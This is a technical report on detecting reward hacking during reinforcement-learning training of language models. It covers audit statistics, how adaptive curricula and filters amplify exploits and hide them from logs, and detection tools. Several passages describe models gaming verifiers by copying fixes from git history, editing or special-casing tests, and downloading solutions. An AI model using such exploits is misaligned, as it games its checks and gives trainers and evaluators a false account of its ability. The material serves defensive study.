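The engineer starts with a stake of 1 in each environment. After each step, the engineer multiplies the stake by the probability of the new data if the exploit is present, divided by their probability if it isn't. When there is no exploit, the expected stake never exceeds 1, and Ville's inequality shows that the chance of it ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For 200 environments and a 5% overall error rate, the threshold is 200 / 0.05 = 4,000, and the engineer can check the stakes as often as desired.

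If the noise is normal, each step increases the natural logarithm of the stake by an average of half the square of the shift, where the shift is measured in standard errors of one step. This average increase is 0.10 for a rise of 0.10 and 5.9 for a rise of 0.75. Detection requires a total increase of 8.3, the logarithm of 4,000, so if the exploit were present from the first step, the smaller rise would take about 80 steps to detect and the larger would take two.

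But an exploit usually appears partway through a run, and by then the stake has shrunk through hundreds of lost bets. The engineer can instead start a new bet at every step and divide the initial stake among them. In an example from Dandapanthula and Ramdas, the bet that begins at step j gets a share of 1 / (j(j + 1)). Detecting an exploit that starts at step 500 then requires an extra log(500 × 501) = 12.4 units of evidence, and a rise of 0.10 takes about 198 steps to detect. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of the field, notes that procedures that control the false discovery rate throughout monitoring are also slow to detect late changes, because their thresholds rise over time.

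Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead propose letting the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. Each new bet gets a full stake, and the threshold stays constant. For 200 environments, at most 1,000 steps and an expected 0.05 false alarms, the threshold is 200 × 1,000 / 0.05, or 4 million. Its logarithm is 15.2, so a rise of 0.10 takes about 145 steps to detect on average, whenever it begins, and a rise of 0.75 takes about three. With the fixed threshold of 5.03, an even chance of detecting the smaller rise would require 121 steps, and only if the window began when the exploit did. By this estimate, being able to stop at any time requires about 20% more data. The guarantee covers only the planned length of the run, and a run twice as long could have twice as many false alarms.

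*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how much data a sequential betting test needs in a different application, detecting when a service secretly substitutes another model for the one a customer requested. The test needed about 28 observations on average for one substitution and 68 for another, comparable to a test with a fixed sample size, and raised false alarms in 0.45% of honest streams. But when the difference between models was very small, it almost never reached a decision within the limit of 200 observations. A sequential test therefore saves data on obvious exploits without making subtle ones easier to detect.

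### The labour of auditing

The number of audits a team needs depends on whether it wants to find a common hack or to show that hacks are rare.

If a share h of an environment's accepted responses are hacks, the chance that n independent audits find none is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives h ≈ 3 / n. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. If 300 audits find no hacks, the hacked share is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Repeating this in all 200 environments takes 60,000 audits, or 5,000 hours at five minutes each.

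| Hacked share to rule out | Audits per environment | Audits for 200 environments |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 5,800 |
| 1% | 299 | 59,800 |

Even 60,000 audits give 95% confidence only for each environment separately. To be 95% confident about all 200 at once, the team has to lower the allowed error rate for each environment from 5% to 0.025%. That takes about 826 audits per environment, or 165,000 in total, using the kind of general formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends over the rule of three. The audited responses should also come from different prompts, because rollouts on one prompt are not independent. At 2.56 prompts per step, an environment needs at least 117 steps to supply 300 prompts, and the model may change a good deal in that time.

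Audits aimed at flagged environments take far less work. Suppose the team audits 20 accepted responses in each of the ten environments with the largest rises and five in each of the other 190. The total is 1,150, about 2% of 60,000. Once the exploit has spread, the ten would include all four flawed environments, where nearly every accepted response is a hack. If five audits in an unflagged environment find no hacks, they rule out a hacked share above about 45%, but they would miss a hack present in 10% of accepted responses more often than not.

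Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, simulated a model that did worse on some chemistry questions and compared ways of choosing which answers to check. An auditor who knew the weak subgroup could demonstrate the failure with 15 to 25 observations. Spreading the checks evenly over known groups had little power to detect the failure, and the model often passed the audit. An auditor that chose each question based on earlier results did much better than the even spread, but not as well as the one who knew the weak subgroup. The failing subgroups in these experiments covered at least 5% of questions, whereas the four flawed environments supply 2% of the prompts, so an auditor without flags from the metrics would have a harder search.

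The betting method also gives an auditor a stopping rule. Suppose the team tolerates a hacked share of 10% and bets on a share of 50%. Each hack then multiplies the stake by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each legitimate response multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. For a single environment the threshold is 20, so two hacks in the first two audits are enough to stop. With the correction for 200 environments the threshold is 4,000, so six hacks in a row are enough. The guarantee holds however the auditor chooses the next environment, so the team can use the flags to guide that choice and change its plan as results come in.

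However, an auditor who concentrates on suspicious environments can't use the raw results to estimate the hacked share of the whole run, because hacks are overrepresented in the sample. That estimate needs a separate random sample. The auditor doesn't have to fix its size in advance, because methods like the one in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) give a confidence interval that remains valid after every audit. Passing a targeted audit also doesn't show that the run is free of hacks. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass supports a conclusion that broad only if the auditor has a large enough budget and a strategy that would eventually find any failing subgroup of the specified size.

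## How adaptive curricula and prompt filters enlarge a confined exploit

The hypothetical run draws its prompts at random, so about 2% of them come from the four flawed environments throughout training. Many trainers instead favour prompts that the model passes only some of the time, because only those produce a learning signal. A task that the model can pass only by cheating joins this group when the model starts to use the exploit and leaves it once the exploit nearly always works. Its share of the training batch therefore grows while the model is learning to cheat and shrinks afterwards.

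### Dynamic sampling

The best-known filter of this kind is dynamic sampling, introduced in *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The share of prompts with only correct answers rose during training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch. Dynamic sampling drops every prompt whose rollouts all pass or all fail, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Adding it to DAPO's other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

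If the pass rate on a prompt is p, all G rollouts pass with probability pᴳ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. The chance that the prompt survives the filter is

survival = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

Suppose that the tasks in the four flawed environments are too hard for the model, so every pass there is a hack. These environments' share of the filtered batch depends on how often the other prompts survive. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used a language model's measured solve rates on about 216,000 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all-pass or all-fail. The table therefore assumes that 56% of the other prompts survive.

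| Pass rate in the flawed environments | Chance that a group of eight survives | Their share of the filtered batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 1.2% |
| 0.30 | 0.94 | 3.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 3.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.57 | 2.0% |
| 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.03% |

The flawed environments' share grows about twelvefold as the pass rate rises from 0.01 to 0.50. Most of that growth brings them from near zero up to the 2% that random drawing would give them, and the share peaks at only 1.75 times that level.

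The peak is higher if the model finds the exploit late, because by then it has mastered many of the honest tasks and the filter drops those too. If the filter keeps only 20% of the other groups, the flawed environments fill about 9% of the batch at a pass rate of 0.50.

These shares overstate the filter's effect on learning. Without the filter, all-pass and all-fail groups stay in the batch but have zero advantages, so the flawed environments supply the same share of the groups that change the model either way. The filter increases the number of useful groups per step, by a factor of about 1.8 when 56% of groups survive and about 5 when 20% do. This increase applies to the exploit and to every honest method. The exploit can take over in fewer steps, but not necessarily after fewer rollouts, because the trainer has to generate extra ones to fill the batch. The gain in steps is probably smaller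 than these factors suggest, since optimisers such as AdamW, which *DAPO* used, rescale each update.

### Hacked prompts leave the logs

Dynamic sampling can also hide an exploit from engineers. If the trainer computes its metrics from the filtered batch, those metrics exclude any prompt on which the exploit works every time.

The pass rate measured from the remaining groups is too low when the true rate is high. Each remaining group of eight has between one and seven passes, so its pass rate can't exceed 0.875. When the true pass rate in the flawed environments is 0.98, their remaining groups average 0.87. An engineer would see a curve that levels off below 0.9, as it might for a task that the model still finds difficult. With a filtered batch of 512 prompts, the flawed environments supply about 18 prompts per step at their peak and about three at a pass rate of 0.98. At 0.999, they supply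 about one prompt every seven steps.

Filtering also removes evidence that auditors could use. If the exploit works 98% of the time and the other prompts have an average pass rate of 0.50, hacks make up nearly 4% of all accepted rollouts before filtering, but only about 1% of those in the filtered batch. If the exploit works 99.9% of the time, their share of the filtered batch falls to about 0.05%.

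The model still cheats whenever it gets those tasks. A KL penalty would pull it back towards its original behaviour on those prompts, but when the filter drops the groups, it drops their KL penalty too. *DAPO* doesn't use a KL penalty at all.

Periodic filtering of the dataset can make the disappearance permanent. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes repeatedly removing the prompts with the highest pass rates, which raises the minimum difficulty as the model improves. Mastered tasks and thoroughly hacked ones both have high pass rates, so a filter like this would remove both.

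The solution is to log every group before filtering. The trainer should record each group's prompt, its environment, how many rollouts passed and whether the filter then dropped the group. It should also save some rollouts from all-pass groups for auditors to read. This takes little extra computation, because the trainer has already generated and graded the rollouts. The trainer should also report the share of all-pass groups for each environment. *DAPO* charts this share for the whole run, but four fully hacked environments out of 200 would raise that overall figure by at most two percentage points.

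Some methods choose prompts before generating any rollouts, so they produce no results for the prompts they skip. HIVE, the method in *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), uses past rewards and entropy to avoid prompts that the model has mastered or can't yet solve, but it leaves every prompt a small chance of selection. A team could go further and fill 5% of each batch at random. In the hypothetical run, that would provide about 26 prompts from the flawed environments every 50 steps, six or seven from each, which is enough to notice a pass rate that has risen from almost zero to almost one.

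### How much weight a rare success gets

The filter decides which groups count, and the advantage formula decides how much each rollout in them counts. If k of G rollouts pass, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each success an advantage of

√((G − k) / k)

A successful rollout's advantage is 2.65 when one in eight succeeds, as given earlier, but only 1.0 when half the group does. With 16 rollouts, a lone success gets 3.87. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a lone success gets this weight even if the model guessed the answer. On a four-option question, guessing alone would produce four correct answers in 16 on average, so a lone success is weak evidence of reasoning.

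However, the figure of 2.65 exaggerates the advantage of being rare. Bay and Yearick prove that a group's total update is the difference between the average directions favoured by its successes and by its failures, multiplied by

√(k(G − k)) / G

This factor is 0.33 for a group with one success in eight and 0.50 for an evenly split group, so the group with one success changes the model less if the directions differ by the same amount. Without the division by the standard deviation, the factors would be 0.11 and 0.25. The division therefore helps a rare exploit moderately, raising its group's influence from 44% to 66% of an evenly split group's.

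Small groups also limit the size of an advantage. At a pass rate of 0.01, a success in a very large group would have an advantage of about 10, but in a group of eight it can't exceed 2.65. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) treats this as an error, because surviving groups understate the value of correct answers on hard prompts.

Some methods deliberately raise the advantage of rare successes. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) doubles the advantage of every success in a group where fewer than half the rollouts pass. In training on mathematics problems, this method beat *DAPO* and two other methods by about 5% or more in average accuracy. On a task with a flawed verifier, the same rule would raise the advantage of a lone hack from 2.65 to 5.3.

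Wang and colleagues propose the opposite, giving every success a fixed advantage and balancing it with penalties on the failures. A group's influence is then proportional to its number of successes, so a group with one success in eight counts a quarter as much as an evenly split group. This should slow an exploit while it is rare. But a group with seven successes in eight would count nearly twice as much as an evenly split one, so a common exploit could grow faster than before. The rule raised a small model's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 34.2 to 36.6. The experiments concerned guessing and inefficient searches, not reward hacks.

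### Curricula that choose prompts in advance

A curriculum can enlarge an exploit more than dynamic sampling does, because a curriculum sets how many rollouts each environment gets. If it gives more rollouts to the flawed environments, their share of the useful groups rises too.

**Intermediate pass rates.** Much recent work selects prompts near a 50% pass rate. *ThinkPrior* (2026) scores prompts with the survival formula. According to a survey in *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), other methods use p(1 − p), which also peaks at 0.5, or keep only prompts within a band of pass rates. MoPPS, which *Manifold Bandits* (2026) uses for comparison, keeps a running estimate of each prompt's pass rate, samples a plausible rate for each prompt, and chooses the prompts whose sampled rates are closest to 0.5.

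Such a method rarely selects a task that the model can't solve, which delays the discovery of an exploit and can prevent it altogether. But if the model discovers the exploit, the method favors the task while the pass rate is near 0.5. Suppose the curriculum selects the 10% of prompts closest to 0.5, and all prompts in the four flawed environments are among them. Those prompts then fill 20% of the batch, ten times their share of the pool. Once the exploit works nearly every time, the curriculum drops these prompts.

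Other curricula make the tasks harder as the model improves. AdaRFT, one of the methods in the survey, adjusts a target difficulty in response to reward. With a single target for the whole run, a confined exploit has little effect on difficulty, since it raises the mean reward by only about 0.015. But one stage of ZAYA1-8B's training adjusted difficulty separately in each environment. If an exploit works at every difficulty level, a controller like that could keep raising the difficulty until honest attempts never pass and only the exploit earns reward. Each environment's difficulty setting is therefore worth logging too, because a climb far above the level of similar environments would be suspicious.

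**Learning progress.** A curriculum can also favour tasks whose pass rates are rising fastest. This is the riskiest rule for a confined exploit, because few honest methods spread as fast. In the original hypothetical run, the pass rate in the flawed environments rises by 0.75 while honest learning adds 0.015 elsewhere. If the curriculum samples in proportion to those gains, the flawed environments' share of the batch is

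(0.02 × 0.75) / (0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.015) ≈ 0.51

That is half the batch, up from 2%. Noise in the other environments' measured gains would lower this share, because some of those environments would appear to improve quickly by chance.

Progress-based sampling drops a task soon after the model stops improving on it. *PAC* (2026) combines learning progress with a measure of how much signal each task provides. Without the progress term, a set of logic puzzles that the model had nearly mastered continued to dominate training, and the model got too little practice in mathematics. Progress-based sampling would also drop an exploited task once the model had fully learned the exploit, but by then the curriculum would have helped the exploit spread.

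**Hard problems.** The last approach gives extra weight or rollouts to problems the model rarely solves. An impossible task, such as one with a wrong reference answer, always looks hard, so the curriculum keeps prioritizing it until an exploit succeeds.

*CurveRL* (2026) compares the weights that different methods put on a prompt. GRPO's weight is 1 / √(p(1 − p)), which is about 10 at a pass rate of 0.01 and 2 at 0.50. A method called MaxRL uses 1/p, which gives 100 and 2. This matters because an exploit normally spreads slowly while it is rare. If the exploit is the only way to pass, a small increase in its log-odds raises the pass rate by p(1 − p) per unit. Multiplying by the weight gives the rate at which the log-odds grow:

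GRPO: √(p(1 − p))    MaxRL: 1 − p

At a pass rate of 0.01, the GRPO rate is a fifth of its value at 0.50, while the MaxRL rate is twice its value at 0.50. MaxRL therefore removes the slow start when groups are very large. A small group may not contain the exploit, and the trainer can't reinforce it until it appears in a sample.

A rare exploit is more likely to appear when a prompt gets more rollouts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that *DAPO* confines training to a narrow band of medium difficulty, and partly for that reason it gives harder prompts more rollouts. An exploit that the model uses in 0.1% of rollouts has a 6% chance of appearing in a group of 64, about eight times its chance in a group of eight. If it appears once in the 64 and earns the only reward, GRPO's formula would give it an advantage of 7.9.

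### What experiments have measured

The formulas imply that dynamic sampling and the curricula above amplify a confined exploit. No published experiment seems to have measured this by training the same model on the same flawed tasks with and without either method and comparing how much it hacked.

The closest evidence comes from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which varied the order of the training prompts. The paper collected 325 runs in which small models were trained with GRPO on programming problems. In most runs, a model could pass by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. The paper recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half the rollouts hacked.

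The order of the problems made a large difference to when hacking began. It began earlier when training started with the easiest problems than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct solutions are left to compete with the hack. They also fitted a simulator to some of the runs and used it to choose four orders that should delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with those orders than with four standard ones. The chosen orders also raised honest accuracy before onset by a relative 4.7%.

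Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to as many as 64 could also make reward hacking start earlier, which supports the concern about giving hard prompts more attempts. But these runs raised the number for every prompt, so each step used more rollouts in total.

The results show that prompt selection can make a model start hacking earlier or later, even if the loophole stays the same. They don't show what an adaptive filter does to a confined exploit, because each prompt order was fixed before training, so it didn't adapt to the model's successes, and the loophole was available on every problem.

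Other projects trained on difficult problems but did not isolate the effect of difficulty. In *Steering RL Training*, which used medium and hard programming problems, a hack that began at 0.09% of responses took over within about 80 to 100 steps. Golechha and colleagues trained with DAPO and reported more consistent hacking after they switched to harder problems, but they also changed other settings.

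Bay and Yearick compared training with and without dynamic sampling in a simulation of 6,000 prompts that each had a single adjustable parameter. Dynamic sampling raised pass rates on the hardest quarter of the prompts fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation contained no reward hacks, but its equations would be the same if every success were a hack. It therefore supports the derivation, but it provides little evidence about how a language model finds an exploit.

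A direct test would plant an exploit in a few environments, train with the filter on and off from the same random seeds, and plot hacking against both training steps and total rollouts. The plot against rollouts is necessary because a filter that only used more rollouts per step would appear to speed up hacking when plotted against steps.

### When filtering reduces hacking

Filters can also remove the tasks where an exploit would have the greatest advantage. Sampling each prompt before training and discarding those the model never solves removes most of the impossible ones. When training stalled, the ZAYA1-8B team could usually trace the problem to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were effectively impossible, or flaws in the verifier or data that made a shortcut easier than reasoning. Pass-rate filters deal with the first two causes but can miss the third, because a prompt that the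 model passes 20% of the time by cheating looks like a good training task.

A better filter checks whether the accepted answers are correct. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), each programming task had a small set of tests that supplied the reward and a much larger set that could expose wrong solutions. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task and counted those that passed the small set but failed the large one. This count predicted well where the trainer would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A team that already samples solutions to measure difficulty could run the larger set of tests on the same samples, then repair or remove the worst tasks. The check would miss an exploit that the starting model almost never uses.

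Zhang's results also suggest that training does not enlarge every flaw. The share of rollouts in which the trainer rewarded a wrong program did not grow over 400 steps of GRPO in any of three small models. The wrong programs were mostly ordinary attempts with bugs that the tests missed, and the models already produced such programs before training. A single trick that works throughout an environment gives the trainer a more consistent behavior to reinforce.

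Other projects have filtered tasks by their content. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) removed programming tasks that were too easy or whose specifications gave away too much or didn't match the intended problem. The model then earned much less reward, which the paper interprets as a sign that the remaining reward reflected real ability more closely. But training reward also fell from 0.197 to 0.090 over part of the run, so the stricter data did not produce steady learning. In *KnowRL* (2025), a model wrote its own tasks and earned reward when its judgements about them agreed. It drifted towards trivially easy or plainly impossible tasks, where agreement was easy to reach. The researchers filtered out tasks with certain keywords or unlikely wording to keep the difficulty balanced.

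Keeping tasks at moderate difficulty also reduces the advantage of an exploit, as in Prime Intellect's experiments. A curriculum centred on a 50% pass rate provides this protection only if the model passes without cheating. The safest version would use the verifier's pass rate minus the share of rollouts that an independent check rejects. A task that the model passes only by cheating would then score near zero, and the curriculum would exclude it however often the exploit worked.

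## Exploits that cut across environment labels

Splitting metrics by environment works well in the hypothetical run because the flaw affects every prompt in four environments and none in the other 196. Many real exploits depend on something narrower than an environment, such as a test file the model can read, a code history that still contains the fix, a phrase in the prompt, or a style that a judge model favours. Such a feature can occur in a few prompts in each of many environments. Those prompts form a hidden stratum, a subset that shares an exploit but has no label of its own in the training logs.

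### One flaw in many environments

Zarov and colleagues audited the Avalon-M1 run and grouped the flaws by mechanism rather than by environment. Of the 147 environments, 60 returned some form of the reference answer to the model, usually in feedback text, metadata or error messages. A flaw can also affect only some of an environment's tasks. In one coding environment, the finished code was still in the repository for 519 of 2,698 tasks, about a fifth.

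Leftover git history is a common flaw of this type. Programmers use git to record each version of a project. Many coding tasks start from an old version of a real project, and the repository may still contain later versions, including the fix. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained models on a mixture of agent tasks, found models exploiting leftover solutions in two training environments and two benchmarks. In one case the model retrieved the fix from git history, and in others it copied the missing code from a build directory or a parallel source folder. A log would have listed these cases under four different labels, although the model was doing much the same thing in all of them.

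### Why the environment split fails

Suppose the exploit in the hypothetical run still affects 2% of prompts, but they are spread evenly over all 200 environments. Each environment's pass rate then rises by only 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015, the same as the mean for the whole run. The formula used earlier for detection with 90% power gives

steps for one environment = (4.76 × 0.35 / 0.015)² / 2.56 ≈ 4,800

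steps for the whole run = (2.93 × 0.35 / 0.015)² / 512 ≈ 9

The whole-run figure is lower because the mean uses 200 times as many prompts and needs only one test. A run of 1,000 steps would end long before the exploit was detectable in any single environment's curve. The overall mean would show a rise within nine steps, but legitimate learning could explain it just as well. Ranking the environments by how much they changed would not help either, because they all change by the same amount.

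The calculation generalises to any split. Let f be the share of a stratum's prompts that the exploit affects, and c the share of all affected prompts that the stratum contains. The run draws about 10.24 affected prompts per step, so the stratum supplies 10.24 × c / f prompts per step, and its pass rate rises by 0.75 × f. Substituting these values gives

steps = (4.76 × 0.35 / 0.75)² / (10.24 × f × c) ≈ 0.48 / (f × c)

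| Stratum | f | c | Steps to detect the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment, exploit spread over all 200 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 4,800 |
| One environment, exploit confined to four | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Prompts that match a rough rule | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Exactly the affected prompts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A split therefore helps only if it lines up at least roughly with the exploit. The rough rule in the table misses half of the affected prompts, and four out of five prompts it selects are unaffected. It would still reveal the exploit about a thousand times sooner than the split by environment.

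### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Medical imaging researchers met this problem earlier. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) examined a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, meaning it ranked a random image with a collapsed lung above a random image without one 87% of the time. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set came with a chest drain, the tube doctors insert as treatment. The AUC was 0.94 for those cases and only 0.77 for cases without a drain. The overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated, while the model did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

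A radiologist found the pattern by reviewing the model's mistakes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried labelling subgroups in advance and clustering images automatically. The equivalents in a training run are auditing responses, tagging prompts and clustering rollouts. Labelling in advance works only for subgroups that someone has thought of, and a reviewer can overlook a rare one.

K-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups around central points, gave mixed results when applied to the model's internal representations of the images. For the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. For X-rays of bones and joints, clustering barely separated the known subgroups. For example, images with surgical hardware made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

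Later work turned this into a field called slice discovery, where a slice is a subset of data with something in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) converted each image into a vector in a space that also represents the meaning of text, then grouped nearby images that had similar labels and predictions. The shared space meant it could also suggest a description of each group. Across 1,235 test settings with known problem slices, it found 36% of those slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

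Discovered groups can reveal poor performance that existing labels miss. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a version of Domino to chest X-rays and found subgroups with accuracy below 60%, although most were around 90%. No subgroup defined by recorded attributes such as age and sex had accuracy that low.

But people can easily misread what a slice has in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 participants groups of images from two slice discovery methods and asked them to describe where the model did badly. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on new images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that type of object.

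| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another discovery method | 49% |
| Random sample of errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. How well a description fitted the images in a slice did not predict whether it was correct. The methods favour images that the model gets wrong, so a slice may consist of the few failures from a group that the model usually handles well. For three quarters of the slices, at least one of the three participants who saw the slice described it differently from the others.

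These methods don't transfer directly to RLVR because they search for errors. Errors can be found in an imaging dataset because it includes the right diagnosis, but a training log records a successful hack as a correct answer. Searching for high error rates would therefore lead the engineer to tasks the model fails rather than tasks where it hacks the reward. The engineer needs to search for something else, such as disagreement with an independent check or an unusually large rise in the pass rate.

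### Splitting by each prompt's own gain

A team that measured every prompt's pass rate before training can look for large gains on individual prompts in any environment. In the hypothetical run, an affected prompt's pass rate rises from about 20% to 95%. If the team compares eight rollouts per prompt from before training with eight current ones, about 88% of affected prompts will show at least five more passes. A prompt whose true pass rate hasn't changed will show a gain that large at most about 1% of the time.

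The affected prompts would therefore make up at least 60% of those with such a large gain, even though they are only 2% of all prompts. In practice the share would be lower, because the model also learns to solve some prompts properly. If the average honest gain of 0.015 came entirely from a few prompts that each rose by 0.75, the affected share would be about 40%, still 20 times the share in a random sample. The list gives an auditor a much better place to start than a random sample, though it doesn't identify the exploit. Features the prompts share may suggest the hidden stratum.

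### Searching for known actions

A team that already suspects an exploit can define a stratum by what the model does. Zarov and colleagues searched tool calls from all 147 environments for signs such as reading a grader's files or downloading from sites that host code. In one audit of a coding environment, 24 of 66 rollouts had downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub. Those rollouts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The environment's overall average of about 0.24 would not show this difference.

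*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar count from an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model. The developers tracked attempts to exploit git history by counting phrases such as "git log --all" in the rollouts. The method works in any environment that gives the model a command line, and it takes almost no effort.

Counting the tasks in which a model runs a known exploit command can underestimate or overestimate how much the exploit raises its score. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared results on SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks, with and without the leaked future git history. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 6.87 points, from 57.45% to 50.58%, although the model had used "git show" to display the known fix in only 4.67% of tasks. Chance could account for a point or two of the difference, but the model could also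 have seen the fix through other commands. GPT-5.4 ran "git show" in 5.33% of tasks but lost only 3.32 points, so it would probably have solved some of those tasks without the leak.

### Hodoscope

A keyword search finds only exploits that someone has thought of. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool for finding others. It compares groups of agent runs and directs a human reviewer to actions that are much more common in one group than in the rest.

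The tool first breaks each run into separate actions, usually one tool call each. A language model summarises every action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summary leaves out the names of projects, files and functions so that actions cluster by behaviour, such as reading code, instead of by project.

Another model turns each summary into a vector, and the tool projects the vectors onto a two-dimensional map where similar actions lie close together. For each group g, it then estimates how densely that group's actions fill each point p and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

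excess at p = density of group g − average density of the other groups

Areas with a large excess appear in red. The reviewer clicks on points there to read the original actions and decides whether they are suspicious. The tool can also produce a reading list that favours actions from these areas but spaces them out so the reviewer doesn't read the same thing repeatedly.

With this method, Zhong and colleagues discovered an unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark where agents rewrite code that the designers removed from a software library. The flaw was that the original code was still in the git history. When they compared the models, they found an unusual cluster of git commands from MiniMax-M2.5, which had used them to find and copy the missing code. The maintainers removed the history and retested the models.

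| Model | Score before the fix | Score after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

These scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the others lost two each. Losing two tasks could partly be chance, but the evidence for MiniMax-M2.5 is stronger. Its average running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as one would expect if it now had to write the code itself.

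The tool also found two exploits that were already public. On SWE-bench, another set of programming tasks, the model iQuest-Coder used "git log" in 79 of its 4,006 actions (2.0%). These actions formed a cluster that a reviewer could identify within minutes. On ImpossibleBench, where no honest solution can pass, the tool separated several forms of cheating, including changes to the tests and special cases written to satisfy them.

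Zhong and colleagues measured the saving in effort by counting how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a confirmed exploit. They also removed parts of the tool to find out which ones mattered.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tool | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No use of density at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
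| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Older, weaker models for summaries and vectors | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full tool reduced the reviewer's reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. The comparison between groups, which is the tool's central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where 1.1% of actions matched the exploit. On the other two benchmarks, looking for dense clusters within one group worked almost as well. These figures depend on the reviewer recognising an exploit on sight. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using "git log" to find the fix, the model called this "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they described the known exploit.

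All three tests used finished models on benchmarks, not models in training. The tool also needs a suitable comparison group. If an exploit is equally common in every environment, comparing environments will not reveal it. An engineer could instead compare the current model with the starting model on the same prompts. This would reveal an exploit that spread during training, even if it spread to every environment at once, but it would also flag any new legitimate method. The engineer could also compare accepted with rejected rollouts on the same prompts, because an exploit that nearly always works will appear almost entirely among the accepted ones.

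Cost limits how much of a run a team can examine. Processing 11,855 actions from the SWE-bench test cost about $35. At that price, processing one step of the hypothetical run would cost about $240 if each of its 4,096 rollouts contained 20 actions. A team would have to use cheaper models, which did nearly as well in the tests, or examine a sample. The prompts with unusually large gains would be good ones to sample.

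### Clustering by how the model reached the answer

Some exploits involve no unusual action. For example, a model can copy an answer hidden in the prompt and then write a plausible derivation. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) detected this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* by cutting off the model's reasoning at several points and making it answer immediately. A model that copies can answer correctly almost from the start, while a model that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning to get the reward.

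In one experiment, about a quarter of the mathematics prompts contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The researchers used k-means to split the responses into two clusters by how early the model could earn the reward. When they asked a language model how the two clusters differed, it identified the disguised answer. When a monitor that read the full reasoning sorted the responses instead, the same comparison did not reveal it. In a related experiment, KL and reasoning length changed in similar ways whether or not the model was hacking, so neither would have revealed the exploit.

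*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) clusters responses by their gradients. The gradient of a response is the direction in which training on it would change the model's weights. The idea is that responses relying on the same shortcut should push the weights in similar directions, even if their wording differs.

A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so the method computes gradients only for small added sets of weights in five layers. It then compresses the result into a short vector, the fingerprint. K-means divides the fingerprints into two clusters, and a reviewer (a strong language model in the experiments) labels each cluster after reading the 16 responses nearest its centre. Every other response gets a score based on which centre is closer.

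The results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of hacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Method | Logic puzzles | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient fingerprints | about 80% | about 80% |
| Cutting off the reasoning | about 60% | about 60% |
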